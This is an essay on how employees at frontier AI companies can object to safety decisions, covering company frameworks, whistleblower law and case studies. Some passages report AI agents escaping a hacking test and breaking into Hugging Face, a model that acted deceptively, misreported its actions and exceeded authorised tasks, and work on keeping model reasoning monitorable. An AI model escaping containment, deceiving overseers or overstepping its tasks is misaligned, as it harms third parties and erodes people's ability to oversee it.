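The NRC's dissenters work for the regulator, where nobody earns more if a reactor keeps running. Engineers at the plants work in a more commercial setting, but they can take a concern to the NRC, which keeps inspectors on site and can order a plant to shut down. American AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release. An employee who loses an internal argument about safety may have no outside body with comparable expertise and powers to turn to.

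Agreed engineering standards also make a dissent easier to judge. Peck could compare a new estimate of ground movement with the figure in the plant's licence, and a panel could check whether he had done so correctly. If the committee member says that the tests for misuse were too weak, her reviewers may have no accepted figure for how strong they should be, and may repeat the committee's disagreement. Thiokol's engineers had no agreed temperature limit for the seals either, so in this respect AI companies are more like the shuttle programme in 1986 than a nuclear plant. They work with a technology whose failures nobody fully understands, and the next release may look safer than it is because earlier ones did no great harm.

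Commercial pressure makes *Challenger* an even closer comparison. NASA was Thiokol's most important customer and plainly wanted to launch. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, and its staff may lose money if their shares fall. These pressures can do damage without corrupting anyone, because they may make people examine an argument for delay more critically than an argument for release.

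Even without a regulator or agreed standards, any company can let a dissenter decline to sign without blocking everyone else, write down both sides of the disagreement, and notify someone two levels up. Letting the work continue during an appeal is harder to copy. Diablo Canyon could keep running during Peck's appeal because the NRC could still have shut it down if he had won. But a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so a dissenter who won her appeal after the release would change nothing. The company would have to hold the release until it had answered her, which would let any one member delay a launch for a few days. This is a real drawback, but a limited one if the company sets a deadline for the review and the reviewers meet it.

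## Who decides in frontier AI companies, and how can staff object?

The seven-person committee settled its release by majority vote. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, committees mostly advise and executives decide, so an employee who disagrees has usually been overruled by an executive, not outvoted. She then has no duty to accept the decision on the ground that everyone had an equal vote. If she ought to accept it, the reason must be her job, the value of having someone settle the question, or the company's record of judging such questions well.

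### From assessment to release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on some that only its staff use. Company specialists write the report, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may develop or release. After approving the report, they send it, their decisions and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees.

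The chief executive and the officer seem to need each other's agreement, so either could hold up a release. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, and the officer will find it hard to keep refusing if the chief executive can appoint someone else. The policy also bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, while the chief executive is a co-founder with a large one. His judgment still has some value, but a dissenter has the same reason to be cautious about it as about the judgment of a committee whose bonuses depend on the launch.

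The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A second decision is sensible here because every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that its share is small beside the other four's 8 points, but if all five go ahead, they add 10 points in total.

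OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, separates advice from decision more clearly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can approve or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, it needs such safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Staff can therefore know which rule applies to a model, but the chief executive or his designee still judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

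A member of the advisory group who loses an argument may owe it to the others to let their view go forward as the group's recommendation. She owes them less once the recommendation reaches the chief executive, who could have rejected it even if the whole group had agreed.

In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review before employees can use a model outside research, and another before the public can use it. According to the post, these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If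 the new framework used the same wording, the company could make a determination without consulting the group and break no rule, so a dissenter could not object that it had skipped a step.

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 are less specific about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a company governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Meta's framework gives the decision to senior managers. xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each kind of danger.

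| Company and date of framework | Who assesses | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company records or publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal specialists, sometimes with outside reviewers | The specialists, through a draft Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk is central | The board, under its general powers | Risk Reports with redactions, analyses of individual models, a log of policy changes |
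| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluation teams | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and its safety committee | Internal records of the group's advice, reports on individual models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Evaluation teams | Not specified | A company governance body | Not specified | Reports on individual models |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Not specified | Senior managers | Not specified | Reports on individual models |
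| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Reports on individual models |

To work out whether a decision binds her, an employee needs to know whose decision it was. An Anthropic or OpenAI employee can look this up in published rules. An employee at one of the other three companies would have to rely on internal rules, which may be clearer than the published ones.

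xAI's framework does have one advantage for a dissenter. It set numerical limits, for example that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests it is supposed to refuse. Anyone with the test results can check that figure without arguing about whose judgment is better. A model could meet the limit and still be dangerous, of course, if the test left out the requests that matter most.

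### Trustees, board committees and auditors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give weight to interests other than its shareholders'. The 2023 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original plan, under which five trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a majority of its board within four years. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust receives regular briefings, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company must consult the Trust about changes to the policy, but the board approves them.

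The Trust cannot directly stop an ordinary release. It usually learns of the decision after the executives have made it, and its strongest power, choosing directors, takes time to have an effect. A member who thinks next week's launch is dangerous would do better to send the Trust evidence than to ask it to overturn the decision. But the arrangement is somewhat more trustworthy because the Trust has no financial stake, and outsiders have more reason to accept oversight by trustees than by shareholders.

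OpenAI's committee has more direct power. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. An employee who can get her evidence to the committee before a launch is appealing to people who can act on it, and their answer deserves more deference than one from the managers she disagreed with. How much more depends on whether the committee examines the evidence itself or only hears the managers' account of it.

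On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, has four layers:

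1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

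The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also calls the accord voluntary.

The fourth layer would help a dissenter who runs one of the controls, because her team's reports should reach directors without passing through the managers who want to launch. An engineer in another department would get no help from it, since none of the layers is a channel for individual employees. The accord also doesn't give the companies' decisions the democratic backing that McMahon looks for, because it was signed by a president and six executives rather than passed by a legislature.

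Outside reviewers can make a company's judgment more reliable if they are free to disagree with it. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the findings depended on it.

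Suppose an employee had argued in July that the company was past the threshold. METR's review shows that a well-informed outsider could take her view seriously, though it does not prove her right. The review came out more than three months after the date of the models it assessed. Anthropic's policy gives reviewers 30 days and lets them finish after the board and the Trust have the report, so a review can correct the next decision more easily than the current one.

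### A promise to pause, and how Anthropic changed it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The rule later became somewhat more flexible. Under the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stricter safeguards that the company couldn't implement at once, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

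Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy's fuller version of this argument, if one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

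Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automating AI research. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, though the company says it would still strongly consider a pause.

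This is a serious consequentialist argument, and it may be correct, but it changes what an employee can say. If she had objected in January 2026 that a new model had reached a threshold and the safeguards for it were not ready, she could have pointed to a published rule and asked how the company would comply with it. If she had made the same objection in March with the same evidence, she would have been giving her opinion on whether going ahead was wise, and her managers could have answered with theirs.

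Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. That would describe a private resolution well, but Anthropic published its promise and other people relied on it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell its rivals why they had joined. A recruit who joined because of the promise to pause has grounds to complain when the company withdraws it, and her managers have less right to tell her that she agreed to accept their decisions.

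Anthropic limits how it can change its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new text and a list of the differences by the day the change takes effect. Executives therefore cannot quietly drop a rule during an argument about a launch, but they could ask the board to change it the same day. A month's notice, except in emergencies, would give staff time to object before the new rule applied to a model they were worried about.

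The policy has been revised often, with five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all of the revisions loosened the rules. Anthropic (2026) explains that the April changes gave the Trust its power to request outside reviews and made clear that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company used that freedom later in the year. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and safeguards, although no incident had prompted the delay. Employees might welcome the delay, but they could not have demanded it.

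How a company defines its terms can matter as much as what it promises. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. The policy gives the example of a year in which progress would normally be equivalent to 9 times as much computing power. At double speed, that year would contain two years' progress, equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. In July, the company specified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. An employee who had understood the threshold differently could no longer rely on that reading once the revision took effect.

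In November, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was relying on what it expected from future models. A day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But the policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so a finding about expected progress doesn't obviously trigger one. A dissenter who says "we have crossed the line" would have to specify whether she means the company or the model.

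### Channels inside the company

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy under their own names or anonymously. They can choose the recipient, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, they can send it to a member of the board. The company promises to investigate, to protect staff who report from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

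These are good protections for someone who has found a concealed test or a broken rule. They are less useful to an outvoted member who accepts that her colleagues followed the rules but thinks they misjudged the evidence, because she has no breach to report. Her best channel is the internal feedback on the Risk Report, which goes to the executives before they decide and to the board and the Trust afterwards, so her objection would reach people with power over the executives. But unlike NASA's procedure for formal dissent, the policy does not guarantee her an answer, and if a launch falls between reports, she may have no occasion to write an objection.

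Timing is also a problem. The company has to notify the board promptly only after it has investigated a concern, and without that notice the board might not hear of the concern for three months. If a launch is a week away, a dissenter needs someone who can delay it while the investigation continues.

Anonymity also depends on how many people could have written the complaint. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could have written a complaint based on it. A complaint about what someone said at a meeting of seven has only seven possible authors, and if it repeats an argument that one of them made aloud, everyone will know who wrote it. The company had previously promised to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance, so the July revision reduced the number of possible authors. It made the change to protect very sensitive information,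 which is a fair reason, but fewer employees can now check whether the public version is misleading.

Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to look for, among other things, concerning behaviour by employees. This could expose someone who tampers with a model or hides a test result. It could also help reveal who sent an anonymous report, by showing who opened an unusual set of files before it arrived. The company could reduce this danger by forbidding investigators to use the logs to identify who reported a concern.

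OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, offers staff an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, staff can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information. The summary is useful to an engineer who had no say in the release. If it shows that the group advised delay and leadership overruled it, the group's expertise gives him no reason to think the launch is safe. xAI's framework promised anonymous reporting of breaches and protection from retaliation.

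Each year an outside party checks whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, but not whether its decisions were good. A finding of full compliance therefore would not show that an outvoted member was wrong to think a decision mistaken.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger or violation to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single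 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors at least quarterly. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably cover the committee member but perhaps not the engineer who loads the model onto the servers. If not, he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

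SB 53 also gives some legal force to companies' own rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework breaks the act, and an employee covered by the act can report it with legal protection. Developers can still rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. A dissenter has to check which document contains the promise. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a breach of the act. In May, OpenAI (2026) also introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as their foundation.

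The law is less help to an employee who only wants to withhold her signature. SB 53 protects disclosures, and California's general law protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity only if the activity would break the law, so it would not cover refusing to approve a legal but unwise release. New York's Labor Law also protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A committee member in New York might therefore be legally protected for a refusal that could get a colleague in San Francisco fired, even if both refused for the same moral reason.

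New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If the committee member knows of such an incident that the company has not reported, she can object that the company may be breaking the law, as well as that its judgment is mistaken.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to their employer or directly to a public authority, and requires whoever receives the report to give feedback, normally within three months. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if earlier reports brought no adequate response or she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive does not protect reports of bad decisions unless they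 involve breaches. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a dissenter with evidence that her company did not assess those risks properly may be reporting a breach.

In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and employers could not make them sign those rights away. Under the legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026, as Mathur describes it, regulators could block a model's release, or even its training, if they found the risk unacceptable. A dissenter could then turn to an outside body, much as nuclear engineers can, and a release that the regulator had examined would have a better claim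 to her cooperation than one approved only by people who profit from it.

### Models that disagree

Some developers also publish guidance on what a model should do when it disagrees with an instruction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to object and to decline to help with something it judges wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist being corrected or shut down, and its refusals should aim at not taking part rather than at controlling the result. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not think the model's judgment is good enough and society has no arrangements for such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec also tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality by whistleblowing. Both companies therefore give models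 less freedom than the law gives employees. Some difference is justified because thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at once, unlike a single employee. But a model that may not report outside the company depends entirely on people inside it to listen to its objections, and those people may be the ones whose decisions it objects to.

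## What happened when people in frontier AI companies disagreed?

Several disputes inside AI companies have become public since 2023. The same questions apply to each: who was entitled to decide, whether they followed their procedure, what the dissenters knew, how they objected, and what changed. But these disputes are not a representative sample. An employee who persuades her manager to postpone a launch has no reason to tell a newspaper, and one who loses the argument and signs off on the launch seldom tells one either. The public record therefore isn't enough to tell how often staff object or how often objecting works. Much of it also comes from participants with reputations to protect.

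### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost his seat and resigned from the company the same day.

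Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Two days later, Altman had his job back, under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had voted against him.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, though his conduct had not obliged it to remove him. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the directors had not made a full inquiry or given him a chance to answer their concerns. The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed him, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information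 about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be true, since a director can lose trust in someone because of what he tells her about safety.

On almost any theory, an employee who thought the dismissal mistaken was free to resign. But the 700 people who threatened to leave together did more than withdraw their work, because they reversed a decision they had no authority to make, however many of them there were. The board existed partly to overrule the company's commercial interests, and many of the staff had a stake in those interests because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In the staff's defence, the directors had told them almost nothing. A body that gives no reasons and has not heard the other side asks for a great deal of trust, and the staff would have had a stronger reason to accept the decision if the board had shown them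 its evidence.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

The following April, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Both had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

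In May, the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Leike's disagreement was about priorities rather than a single vote or launch, and no procedure existed for settling it. The executives could decide how to divide the computing power, but because of the promise, Leike could object without relying on his own judgment of the risks. A person in his position may resign and give reasons in general terms without revealing anything confidential.

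Other people who left had been quieter, and a few days later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a possible reason in Vox. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, had refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

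Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. The signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he read every clause. Soon afterwards, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

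Such a promise has little force on Owens's account of consent, because employees who refused to make it risked losing pay they had already earned. Even if they had promised silence freely, other people would still have an interest in hearing about a danger to them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous route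 existed, staff should try it before going public. De George similarly holds that disclosure should come after internal channels, but he assumes those channels exist, whereas these employees were asking for them.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year, and California has since required large developers to provide anonymous reporting. The letter may have encouraged both, but the order of events does not prove it.

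### Objections to military work

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The 2018 protest had changed Google's decision, but managers could still reverse it, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge about weapons.

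In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI answered that its agreement ruled out both uses. This did not address the procedural part of her objection, since a company can agree to acceptable terms without deliberating enough.

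These decisions have some democratic backing that a product launch lacks, because elected officials choose what the armed forces buy. That may be a reason for an engineer not to sabotage the work, but it is a much weaker reason for him to do it himself, since the government can hire someone else and the people living under the drones have no vote in American elections. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity would support refusal if he reasonably believed his work would contribute substantially to a wrong, but it would not by itself support disclosing military secrets.

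### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

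The newspaper saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are reasonably well documented, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees. A company spokesman said that OpenAI took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them, but admitted that it needed to move faster. The complaint seems to have been old. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say that some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

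This is the public case most like the release committee. The dissenters thought a precaution was inadequate, told the people entitled to decide, and lost. The reply was about the timetable and did not address their doubt about monitoring, so it gave them little reason to defer.

The two employees could therefore have declined to run the tests, and they had good grounds to go to the board's safety committee, though no public account reports whether they did. Going to a newspaper before trying the board would have been harder to justify under De George's conditions. The attack doesn't settle whether the executives were wrong at the time, because people who warn about monitoring do not necessarily foresee a particular break-in. But if the executives' reply was as reported, they made a mistake regardless of the attack, because they answered a question about risk by giving a release date.

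### A letter that the executives signed too

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow progress deliberately. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and soon had more than 1,200.

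The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; and Jan Leike, who was by then at Anthropic. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes statements from OpenAI and Anthropic supporting the idea. Meta declined to comment.

The signatories asked a government to make a different decision possible, without refusing to carry out any decision themselves. Every theory permits this, and they ran little risk because their chief executives joined them. They did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better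 than a panicked response to a crisis. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees think their own company is going too fast.

The letter is still useful to a dissenter because it says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and several of the people who decide on releases signed it. If one of them later tells an employee that a launch date reflects only the safety evidence, the employee has good reason to ask how the company kept that pressure out of the decision.

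The letter also describes something close to a prisoner's dilemma between companies, which a vote inside one company cannot solve. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that no one is willing to stop unilaterally and that the companies have to coordinate. Amodei and Altman both backed "pacing" again in September. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to this, because the attack had already led Altman to suggest on a podcast that the industry might need to slow down.

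### One researcher leaves and another stays

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

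According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He therefore accused no particular person of breaking a rule and did not challenge a particular release.

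The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

The two men apparently agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon was in much the same position as Bernard Williams's chemist, George, since someone else would do the work if he didn't. Hubinger could answer that his work is meant to reduce the danger, so leaving would make matters worse. Each man's choice is coherent if he believes it is what he ought to do, and neither owed it to the other to make the same choice.

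The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* calls Coxon a whistleblower, which does not quite fit because he revealed no hidden wrongdoing. He mostly gave his opinion of the industry and described what his colleagues believed, which needs less justification than a leak. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he was probably not after money. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

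Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had already supported the idea in July.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, a day before its annual conference for developers, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. It had improved on others, such as giving up less often when a task became hard.

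According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing. Press reports do not say whether the chief executive himself decided to cancel the release, or identify anyone who argued for going ahead. The decision may have been easy, a member of staff may have argued for it for weeks, or a minority who thought the model was good enough may have been outvoted.

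That minority would have had a strong duty to comply. Holding the model back meant losing a product and perhaps a bonus, but it put no comparable risk on strangers, and the company could reverse the decision the following month. They had also joined a company that tests models before release, and they could check the test result against the earlier model's. Even an extreme consequentialist would need to be very confident before releasing the model against such a decision.

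Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. This would not reassure someone worried about events like the July attack on Hugging Face. One of the models involved was unreleased, so a high bar for release protects outsiders from only part of the danger.

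### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Some new designs would let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

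Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, from the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the website The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak, and its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had been using disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to write to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

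Both sides agree on most of these events. They disagree about the reasons.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
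| Balesni | He used disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but about clear policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, suspects a pretext because the three were given different and rather weak reasons at simultaneous meetings.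 But an honest inquiry could also find that three people had broken different rules. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing OpenAI's evidence.

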